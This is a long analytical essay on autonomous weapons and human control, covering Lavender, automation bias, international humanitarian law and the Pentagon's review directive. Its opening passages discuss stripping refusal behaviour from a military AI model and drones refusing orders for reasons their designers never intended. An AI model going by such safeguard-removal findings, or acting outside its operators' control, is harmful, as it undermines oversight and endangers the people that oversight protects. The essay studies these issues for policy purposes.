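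The military has legitimate questions about weapons that can refuse orders, and one that wrongly refuses to fire could get soldiers killed. Suppose that one order in 10,000 is unlawful and the software wrongly refuses 1 percent of lawful orders. It will then block about 100 lawful orders for each unlawful one it stops, and soldiers will soon demand a way to switch it off. This is a good reason to start with force used at home, where unlawful orders are a greater political danger and a delay usually does less harm. A legislature can overrule the military by making refusal of unlawful orders a condition of funding.

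Anyone who can update the software can also remove the refusal. In the same study, modifying one military model made it answer 66.5 percentage points more of the questions, while its performance on other military tasks fell by only 2 percent on average. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest chips that run only certified law-following agents. Such chips would make removal harder but not impossible for a government that owns the machines and has time to work on them.

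Each update could require approval from several officials in different branches, and inspectors could compare the software in randomly chosen machines with the approved version. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards, but argues that the leader would need other people's agreement to remove some of them, and that a leader who never sees an easy opportunity may never try. This seems right for a cautious leader, but a determined one would be stopped only if the engineers or inspectors refused to cooperate.

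A machine that can refuse orders may be harder to control. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably follow any set of constraints, so a drone might refuse for reasons its designers never intended. The safest design would let it decline to attack but never ignore an order to stop. A drone built this way could not fight its own operators, but it could fail to defend a lawful government. A rebel with access to the controls could order the drones that guard parliament to stand down, which is a good reason to keep some human guards there.

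## What human control means and whether people exercise it

Software that refuses unlawful orders is still experimental, so governments mostly promise instead that a person will control each weapon. That promise can cover several different jobs, and in some of them the person has little chance of preventing a mistake.

### Approving, vetoing and setting limits

In the strictest arrangement, which military writers call having a human "in the loop", software may find the target, but a person must approve each attack. With a human "on the loop", the weapon attacks unless a supervisor stops it in time, so it will go ahead if the supervisor is distracted or the radio link fails. A weapon that needs approval would not fire in those cases. The loosest arrangement lets a person set limits in advance, such as an area, a time and a type of target, and then leave the weapon to operate within them.

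According to NDTV, the American military's revised targeting doctrine describes human approval as current practice but anticipates a move towards human monitoring. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, cites research suggesting that people who only monitor an automated system can lose track of the situation and find it harder to intervene. Time pressure may then make their oversight "more formal than meaningful".

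The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is compatible with all of these arrangements. As Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains, the Pentagon directive applies the standard to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and prohibits neither. Under that wording, a commander might exercise judgment hours before an attack, when deciding where a weapon may search. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn suggest in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that lawmakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is, not whether it is autonomous.

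### The origin of "meaningful human control"

The best-known stricter standard comes from Article 36, a British campaign group. In March 2013 a defence minister promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a 2011 note on military doctrine had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and considered this legal if the controlling system assessed the law properly. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (April 2013) pointed out that somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission. A promise of human control therefore means little until the government explains how much control it would require.

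Article 36 proposed that meaningful control requires at least information, action and accountability. The operator and planners must know about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's likely effects and the reason for suggesting a particular object as a target. An operator must start the attack by a positive act. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. Article 36 (2015) later added that control had to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them.

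The group wanted meaningful human control over "individual attacks". One attack may hit several objects, but control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need fresh thought about the target and its surroundings. Others soon dropped those two words. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that "meaningful human control" could refer to control over weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks, and asked people to specify which they meant. An officer who can switch off a drone swarm controls a weapon system, but she doesn't control individual attacks if the swarm makes 50 of them before she looks at the screen.

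### Tracking and tracing

Engineers still lacked a theory from which to derive a design. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) took one from the debate on free will. An influential view in that debate is that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and derived two conditions for meaningful human control.

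The tracking condition requires the whole system, including its operators, to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, including when circumstances change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs. It scored well by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A targeting system could likewise pass its tests for the wrong reason and then fail in a different city.

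Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also understand that others may hold them responsible for those effects. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that using it properly is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, then nobody meets the condition, even if everyone means well.

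Neither condition requires someone to approve each attack just before it happens. Some scholars, including Peter Asaro, think such approval is always necessary, while another, Roorda, thinks NATO's existing procedures for planning attacks can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can control a weapon from a distance in time and space, but they doubt that commanders would currently understand the weapon well enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including whether it can follow the law where it would be used, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and whether her staff could deactivate it immediately.

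A weapon can meet both conditions and still serve a criminal purpose. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon does what she wants and the blame can be traced to her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that she has meaningful human control. Their theory therefore helps prevent accidents and identify culprits, but it doesn't help stop deliberate crimes.

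### Four weapons

A landmine explodes under any heavy enough weight, whether a soldier or a child, so it fails the tracking condition almost anywhere civilians live. The engineer who laid it may understand it fully and accept responsibility, which satisfies the tracing condition for a while, but the mine may still work twenty years later, when he is dead and his map is lost. Control can also come from changing a machine's surroundings, as when a city gives driverless cars their own lanes. An army can similarly control a minefield by fencing and guarding it, but only until the guards leave.

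People can have much better control over a ship's automatic anti-missile gun. Its operators know what triggers it, and they decide where and for how long to switch it on. Few harmless objects fly towards a ship at the speed of a missile in the open sea, but the same settings could be disastrous near a busy airport. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tell of a British Goalkeeper gun in the Falklands War that classified an Argentine Exocet missile as friendly because Britain's French allies used the same type. The story can't be right as told, since the Royal Navy acquired Goalkeeper only after that war, but it illustrates that a missile's shape and speed don't show who fired it.

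Human control over a loitering munition, which circles until it attacks, depends largely on how long it flies after a person's last decision. According to Transformer, the American-supplied Bumblebee drone in Ukraine can finish an attack by itself once a person has selected the target. If that takes 20 seconds, the operator's reasons will usually still apply when it strikes. A Harpy can circle for over two hours, during which soldiers may surrender or civilians may arrive. It meets the tracking condition only if it can detect such changes, or if its operators choose an area where such changes are very unlikely.

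The tracking condition applies to target-recommendation software and its users together. The software's defenders can say that people control every attack because it doesn't fire weapons, but the combined system can still fail the condition. If the software infers from a man's phone contacts that he is a fighter, and the analyst never checks the underlying intelligence, the combined system responds to phone contacts rather than to whether he is a fighter. The analyst's approval improves the system only to the extent that she brings in other information. The tracing condition also requires her, or someone else in the chain, to know how often the software is wrong and to feel responsible when it is.

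### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence units shot down two aircraft from their own side. On 23 March a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not respond to an electronic identification check, probably because of a fault. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

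The crew that destroyed the Tornado could have held fire, so it had the authority that human control requires, but it had very little information with which to contradict the system. Its unit lacked part of its communications equipment and could not easily consult anyone with a wider view of the airspace. According to the British inquiry, Patriot crews were also trained to react quickly and trust the system, and the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited for its flight path to change.

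### The dispute over Lavender

Much of the later debate concerns Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that it had given almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for resemblance to known militants. Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, relays the officers' claims that Lavender listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets and that the army knew it was only 90 percent accurate. Its training data reportedly included some civil defence workers. Meyer's magazine, *Fortune*, could not verify the officers' accounts.

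The officers also claimed that hardly anyone checked the results. Longreads (2024) quotes a source who normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The source described people as a "rubber stamp". By these accounts, early in the war the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence. It reportedly also accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one junior militant.

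The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Its published account says that a trained analyst must identify each target, that an authorised officer must approve it, and that technology may not identify targets in their place. An army spokesman quoted by SpaceWar said a field commander must also approve each target. SpaceWar wrote that it was unclear how he distinguished such a database from a target list, since Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target.

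These accounts can be reconciled because the army described its rules, while the officers described what people did under pressure. An analyst and a commander can both sign a file in under a minute. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that any hurried review probably resulted from fatigue, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite reasons to doubt it. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of the army's digital tools in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which would make a quick review more dangerous.

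But people outside the army also dispute the claim about seconds. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think it was probably wrong. Citing an investigation by *The Washington Post*, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target Israeli commanders required. If so, the commanders had real control and chose a permissive policy. A critic in the *Post*'s reporting, carried by the NZ Herald, blamed the death toll on a higher tolerance for civilian casualties combined with faster targeting and doubtful accuracy. The army responded that its tools had reduced harm to civilians. If analysts were trusting the software too much, giving them longer to review targets would help, but it would not change a policy that accepts 20 civilian deaths for one junior fighter.

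### Twenty seconds per target

Going by the reported figures, a quick approval could achieve little. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each target gets through 180 an hour. If 10 percent are wrong, 18 of those targets are mistakes, and a reviewer who catches half of them still approves nine. The reviewer would probably catch fewer than half by checking only whether the target is male, because that check doesn't distinguish militants from other men.

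A second reviewer who independently caught half of the remaining mistakes would leave four or five. But if both reviewers looked at the same file and trusted the same score, the second would miss most of the mistakes the first had missed, and a second signature would add little protection.

A 10 percent error rate on a list of 37,000 names means 3,700 mistakes. Ten analysts splitting the list would each need about 21 hours at 20 seconds per name, or 617 hours (about 77 eight-hour days) at ten minutes per name. An army that produces targets faster than its analysts can review them must hire more analysts, leave some targets waiting or shorten the review.

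American forces face the same choice. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps identify targets, let about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war with Iran, the system reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Critics at a Washington hearing that September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A smaller staff also has fewer people who might notice a mistake.

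### Experiments on automation bias

Kahn and colleagues ran what they call the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or younger with some university education, who had done the same task in an earlier survey.

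In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, and the public did so 9.0 percent of the time. Both percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when told that their adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when told that it was still being tested. For the public, the difference was negligible.

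Both groups rejected correct AI advice much more often, in about 45 percent of the easier rounds. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, or undue distrust of a machine. The figure probably exaggerates the problem, because it covers about as many rounds as one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which people had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

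The cadets' results are encouraging, but the task was far easier than real targeting. Participants were not tired from hours of reviewing names, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. The experiment could not measure what happens when software misses something and people fail to notice. It also does not prove that West Point's training made the difference, since the cadets knew more about AI to begin with and took the survey three years after the public did.

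Knowing a little about AI may make automation bias worse. The earlier survey, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), covered 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little more knowledge, then levelled off among those who knew the most. The researchers did not randomly assign people to learn about AI, so the pattern could have other causes, but it gives armed forces a reason to be wary of a one-day introductory course.

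### The case against requiring approval

Requiring a person to approve each shot can be fatal in missile defence. Suppose ten missiles will hit a ship in 30 seconds and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, so she can stop only three. If the gun fires automatically and she can only veto, it can engage all ten, but she may have time to correct no more than three mistakes. The argument for automatic fire is much weaker when the target is a suspected militant asleep at home, because the attack can usually wait while someone checks who he is and who else is in the building.

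People also make fatal mistakes when they overrule machines. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues attribute this to the crew, who were under extreme stress and rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system. The navy's inquiry similarly found that the ship's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending. People approved this attack, so a rule requiring human approval of every attack would not have prevented it.

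Better software might spare more civilians than better review. If the error rate in the earlier example fell from 10 percent to 2 percent, three or four of the 180 targets would be wrong before any review. With the worse system, nine would be wrong even after a reviewer had caught half the mistakes. Fewer people would therefore die by mistake with the better system, even if its reviewers caught almost no errors.

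This is a good argument for testing weapons thoroughly, but it depends on an error rate measured under the conditions in which the weapon will operate. Enemies change their behaviour, and software trained in one city may rely on features that have a different meaning in another. The argument also covers only mistakes. A perfectly accurate system would find a president's opponents as reliably as it finds enemy soldiers, while a human reviewer might refuse to approve an attack on those opponents.

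The *Vincennes* case also suggests a compromise when there is time. One person could be allowed to stop an attack that the software recommends, while attacking something it identifies as civilian would require a second person's agreement. Crews would still need a way to defend themselves if the software mistook an incoming missile for an airliner.

### Measures that have evidence behind them

Research that Kahn and colleagues cite finds that automation bias falls most when a system's design prompts users to engage critically with its output and verify it independently. For targeting, that could mean showing an analyst the raw intelligence and asking for her own assessment before she sees the system's score. Merely adding an explanation of the score can backfire, because explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little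 about AI.

Making the software more accurate does not remove the need for such prompts. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more errors of automation bias when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. People who rarely see mistakes stop looking for them. An army could plant files with known errors in the analysts' work, with a safeguard to keep anyone from acting on them. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-ray screens. If analysts caught 10 of 20 planted errors, the army would know that its review stopped about half the mistakes of that kind, instead of assuming that it stopped them all.

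The evidence for training is weaker. West Point's results are consistent with a benefit from long training that covers the limits of AI, and they suggest that operators can use information about how thoroughly a system has been tested. But training can't give an analyst more time. Reviewing 180 targets for ten minutes each would take 30 hours of work, so an army that wanted to finish within an hour would need 30 reviewers instead of one.

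## The laws of war and responsibility for a machine's attack

A person who has too little time or information to catch a machine's mistakes may still have to answer for them in court. The relevant rules are the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law. They come mainly from the Geneva Conventions of 1949, their Additional Protocol I of 1977, and customary law, which states follow because they regard it as binding. Governments agree that these rules apply to autonomous weapons, although hardly any of the rules mention such weapons. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions determine whether an attack is lawful.

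### Distinction

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on enemy fighters and military objectives, never on civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at that time. A tank is a military objective by nature, while a hotel is one by use only while troops are staying there. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains why this matters for software. A weapon can recognise an enemy submarine by its sonar signature and direction of travel, but a utility truck that soldiers have borrowed looks much like one full of fleeing civilians.

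People are harder to classify than objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers may attack a civilian as a fighter if he is stealing weapons from a base to help the enemy, but not if he is stealing them to sell, even though both thefts would look the same on camera.

Soldiers are also protected when they are wounded, unconscious or surrendering, but countries have not agreed on a gesture for surrender. The United States and Canada regard a white flag as a request to negotiate, while France and Belgium regard it as surrender. A man putting down a rifle can produce almost the same sensor readings as a man picking one up. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, sees an "incredibly high" risk of mistakes because current systems do not understand context as people do, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*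 (2026). Human soldiers also misread surrender, and her warning is about current technology.

### Proportionality

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Harm to enemy soldiers does not count toward the expected harm.

Suppose a drone has two hours to find and destroy tanks in an area ten kilometres across. One tank is in an empty field. Another is parked beside a block of flats, and the drone's camera can't show how many people are inside. By the second hour the battle may be over, and destroying either tank would then gain the army very little. To apply the proportionality rule, the software would need to estimate both the number of people in the building and the tank's importance to the battle at that moment.

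The ICRC says the commander must make this judgment before activating the weapon, and for every strike it could carry out. The commander can do that only if the weapon operates briefly, in a small area and away from civilians.

Lawyers also disagree about what counts as a single attack. Several governments, including those of the United States and Britain, measure military advantage over an attack as a whole. Suppose a swarm carries out ten strikes. Nine destroy radars and harm no civilians, while the tenth destroys an empty supply truck and kills eight civilians. The ten targets together might seem to justify eight deaths, but the tenth strike, judged alone, would probably be unlawful. The ICRC treats each strike on a separate target as an attack in itself. It would count the strikes' advantages together only if they had a common objective, such as a single air-defence system.

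### Precautions

Attackers must do everything feasible to check that a target is lawful, to choose the weapons and tactics that will cause the least harm to civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. They must also warn civilians if circumstances permit. An autonomous weapon would have to detect, for example, that a bus it had identified as a troop carrier now had children on board, and abandon the attack. A person could do this instead, but only with a working communications link to the weapon and enough time to intervene.

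The ICRC argues that a self-deactivation feature does not by itself satisfy the duty. The duty may require a commander to use another weapon that someone can stop, if this is feasible and would reduce the harm to civilians. By the same reasoning, the commander should use the autonomous drone if the only alternative is unguided artillery that would kill more civilians.

### Legal review of new weapons

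Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether using it would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) describes this requirement as codifying the existing duty to carry out international rules in good faith. An important question for an autonomous weapon is whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires.

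Article 36 doesn't prescribe a review procedure. Sweden and the United States were reviewing weapons before the protocol existed, and the United States still does without having ratified it. Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom also have procedures, but the ICRC's *Review of new weapons* counts only a few countries with formal procedures. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result, so outsiders usually can't tell how demanding a review was.

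Legal reviews of weapons suit weapons that stay the same. An artillery shell that passes will behave in much the same way ten years later, but an army may retrain a drone's target-recognition software every few weeks. The ICRC considers a new review necessary whenever a change affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets. If a review takes eight weeks and a new version appears every two weeks, the lawyers will be about four versions behind. The army must then use either software that nobody has reviewed or old software that the enemy may have learned to deceive.

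Lawyers could reduce the delay by approving in advance a set of tests that every new version must pass. This would work for routine updates, but not for a weapon that keeps learning after launch, because nobody can test a version that does not exist yet. The ICRC thinks such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

### The Martens clause

Some opponents of autonomous weapons appeal to a more general rule. In 1899 the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens drafted a clause for the first Hague peace conference to protect people in situations that no treaty covered. The version in Protocol I places civilians and soldiers under the protection of established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

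The argument is that the clause forbids machines that choose whom to kill, because no treaty specifically covers them, letting them make that choice denies people's dignity, and much of the public finds it repugnant. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch made part of this case in 2021, when she attributed much of the opposition to "moral repulsion", as Truthout's *Biden Administration Rejects Calls for Ban on "Killer Robots"* reports.

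The usual reply is that the clause helps judges interpret other rules but does not create a ban by itself. In 2000 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that humanity and public conscience are not independent sources of law, though courts should turn to them when a rule is imprecise. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice praised the clause as a way to deal with new military technology but did not find a complete ban on nuclear weapons. Public conscience is also hard to measure, and in Horowitz's experiments it depended on whether American troops would benefit.

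The reply seems right, and Docherty herself called for a new treaty to "fill the gap". Dorf argues that customary international law may already prohibit deploying autonomous weapons. But such law depends largely on what states do and accept as law, and several powerful states are developing these weapons while denying that any such ban exists.

### A drone kills soldiers who are surrendering

Suppose an operator, on her commander's orders, activates an autonomous drone that will attack enemy infantry in a trench for one hour. After 40 minutes, six soldiers put down their rifles and raise their hands. The software classifies them as armed infantry, and the drone kills them.

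A soldier who shot these men on purpose would be guilty of a war crime. For the drone attack, guilt depends on the mental element, which is what a person must have known or intended. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. The court's judges have interpreted this to mean that someone who did not aim at a result must at least have been virtually certain of it. Knowingly taking a risk is not enough. (The United States, Russia and Israel have not joined the court.)

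If the operator saw the men surrender on video and deliberately let the drone continue, prosecutors would have a strong case. If the radio link had failed, or she was supervising 30 drones and watching another one, she would not have known about the surrender. Many national courts could still convict her of manslaughter or a negligence offence, but only if she had been careless, and an operator who followed her training and used an approved weapon in an approved area probably was not.

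The commander could be guilty because of his own order. Fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors is a crime, and the ICRC warns that using weapons that can't recognise surrender, especially in swarms, may break this rule. But under the Rome Statute, the commander must have declared or ordered that there be no survivors, and he may only have failed to consider that possibility.

Test results might supply the missing knowledge. Suppose the software misreads surrender 2 percent of the time in tests, and the commander sends out 500 drones that will each meet one surrendering group. He should expect about ten unlawful attacks, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99 percent. A prosecutor could argue that he was virtually certain to kill surrendering soldiers, even though he did not know which ones. His lawyers would answer that every army knows some of its shells will hit people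 who have just surrendered, and that courts don't treat a known error rate as intent. It is hard to predict which argument a court would accept.

Command responsibility sets a lower standard. A commander is guilty if he knew or should have known that his forces were committing crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. But this doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. A machine can't commit one, and an operator who lacked the necessary knowledge has not committed one either.

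The programmer may have written the software years earlier, in peacetime. To convict him of assisting a war crime, prosecutors at the International Criminal Court would need to show that he acted for the purpose of making the crime easier to commit. The Yugoslavia tribunal required only that the person assisting knew he was helping with a crime, but a programmer who made an honest mistake would not have known that. He may also have written only a small part of a program that hundreds of people worked on.

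The International Criminal Court can't try companies, but families could sue the manufacturer for selling a defective product, and in many countries they would not have to prove intent or carelessness. In the United States, the Supreme Court protects military contractors from most claims over design defects if they followed precise, government-approved specifications and warned the government of dangers they knew about. When relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner in 1988 sued the government and the companies behind the *Vincennes*'s air-defence system, a federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims because the shootdown was a combat operation.

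The state is the easiest to hold responsible, because international law attributes the conduct of its armed forces to it and no general rule requires proof that anyone intended the breach. Governments may still dispute whether a breach occurred. Protocol I protects a person whom the attacker recognises, or "in the circumstances, should" recognise, as surrendering. The state could claim that nobody was in a position to recognise a surrender, while the victims' government would reply that any soldier at the trench would have seen raised hands. The reply is stronger, because otherwise an army could escape the rule by keeping its people far away.

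Enforcement is the larger problem. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and immunity usually prevents families from suing a foreign government in their own courts. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the relatives of Iranians killed on the airliner, without accepting legal liability.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

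In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an aircraft under the control of advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who clearly want to surrender. He argued that nobody could fairly take the blame, a problem now called the responsibility gap. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
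2. When an autonomous weapon kills, the candidates are its programmers, the commander who sent it, and the machine.
3. The programmers are not responsible, because the machine learns and makes choices they could not predict. If they warned the army about this, the army accepted the risk.
4. The commander is not responsible, because his orders did not determine which target the machine chose.
5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer.
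6. Using such weapons in war is therefore wrong.

Premise 5 is the least controversial. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, likewise argues that objects cannot be held accountable, as Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'* reports.

Critics of premise 4 say the commander can be reckless in deploying the weapon. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even though he did not choose which one. Sparrow was writing about machines that act on reasons of their own, but the drone at the trench has a known error rate, so its commander has much less excuse.

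If the army tested the drone well and had good reason to use it, nobody was reckless, even though the drone killed six men who had surrendered. But soldiers also kill people through honest and reasonable mistakes, and few philosophers conclude from this that all wars are wrong. Requiring a culprit for every death is therefore too strong, and Premise 1 is more plausible if it requires only that someone answer for the decision to use the weapon.

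Legislatures could also extend command responsibility to machines. A commander would be guilty if he should have known that a weapon would do something that would be a crime if a soldier did it, and he failed to prevent it. This would give commanders a strong reason to learn what their weapons can't do. But it would also expose them to serious charges over software that they may be unable to examine.

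The state is another candidate for responsibility, which challenges premise 2. In *War Torts* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed making states pay for serious violations of the laws of war even when no individual is guilty. Strict liability, which requires no fault, would go further. A 1972 treaty already applies it to satellites. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. Compensation can help victims and encourage better testing, but taxpayers fund it, and a rich government may treat it as a routine expense.

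The responsibility gap therefore exists, but it is narrower than Sparrow thought and mainly affects criminal liability for weapons that people used in good faith. A ruler who has drones programmed to kill prisoners intends the killings, just as he would if he ordered soldiers to kill them. Prosecutors may find his intent harder to prove, since he might have to tell only one engineer instead of a whole company of soldiers.

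### Whether existing law is enough

In a 2017 paper published by the Department of Defense, the United States called the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. It repeated this position in a paper of 4 November 2026, according to Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци*, which relays *Newsweek*. There it argued that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians. It added that governments can update non-binding rules faster than a treaty, and that a treaty would bind only the states that ratified it.

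The United States holds that responsibility stays with commanders, operators and the people who design or approve a weapon, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains. The principle is sound for assigning duties, but it can't give a court the proof of knowledge or intent it needs to convict.

In 2024 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and four other countries joined the United States in proposing draft articles based on existing law. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists the proposal.

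In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) says that existing law restricts autonomous weapons but "does not provide all the answers". It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, within limits on time and area, and only where no civilians are present. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) criticizes draft rules from UN talks for omitting both the ban on targeting people and the restriction to objects that are military by nature.

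The ICRC derives most of these limits from existing law. It still wants a treaty because states disagree about what that law requires and each reviews its own weapons, though the United States could question the need to repeat existing law. The history of landmines supports the ICRC's view. The general ban on indiscriminate attacks already applied to mines, but the number of victims fell sharply only after most states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The ICRC's case is strongest for weapons that target people, because a person's legal status can change in seconds. It is weaker for weapons that target radars or incoming missiles, which armies have used for years and which the ICRC would still allow. A News reports that in November 2026 governments agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding.

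### Unauthorised wars and force at home

The laws of war apply equally to both sides, no matter who started the war or whether a legislature approved it. A drone operator in a war that Congress never authorised commits no war crime if she attacks only lawful targets and obeys the other laws of war. International law has separate rules against aggression, but a government can go to war without its parliament's approval and still comply with them.

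These laws also apply only in armed conflict, not in riots or isolated violence. Human rights groups warn that security forces in repressive states could acquire autonomous weapons, and WGCU notes that someone could in theory program a swarm to kill everyone carrying a poster. Criminal law and human rights law would cover such an attack at a demonstration, but the rules on distinction and proportionality in war would not. The ICRC expects that police would probably violate human rights law if they used autonomous weapons that target people. Article 36 might not require a review of such weapons before police received them, because an interior ministry could say that it was not acquiring them for war.

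## National and international rules requiring human control

The general laws of war barely specify who or what must choose a target, so some governments have adopted or proposed rules that address human control directly. How strict these rules are matters for civilians near a target. Who can change them matters just as much to anyone worried about an unchecked ruler, because a government that can rewrite a rule by itself can remove the limit whenever it wants.

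| Instrument | Who can change it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | The Department of Defense | Latest public version from January 2023; rewrite ordered |
| Presidential memorandum on military AI | The president | In force since June 2026 |
| Senate committee's human-judgment text | Congress with the president, or two-thirds of both houses over his veto | Not law |
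| Protocol to the UN weapons convention | The parties, by consensus | Two years of drafting ahead |
| Treaty outside that convention | The states that join it | No negotiations yet |

### The Pentagon's directive

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." The rule mainly governs design. The armed services must also train operators to exercise that judgment, but the directive does not require a person to decide on each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the 2012 version did not use the phrase "human in the loop," and the 2023 version does not use it either.

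The directive requires a weapon to finish an attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request more input from the operator.

A new autonomous weapon normally has to pass two senior reviews. In the first, before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the project. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps attacks within set limits and accounts for risks to people and things other than the target. They also require a plan for realistic testing and a preliminary legal review.

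The second review comes before the forces may use the weapon, and the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The officials now check results instead of plans. Tests must have shown how the weapon performs against an enemy who tries to defeat it. They must also have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers must have completed a full review. A later version must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ substantially from what the officials approved.

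Any one of the three officials can stop a weapon at either stage, so the process could well catch a bad design. It offers much less protection against a president who wants to misuse a well-designed weapon, because all the reviewers answer to him.

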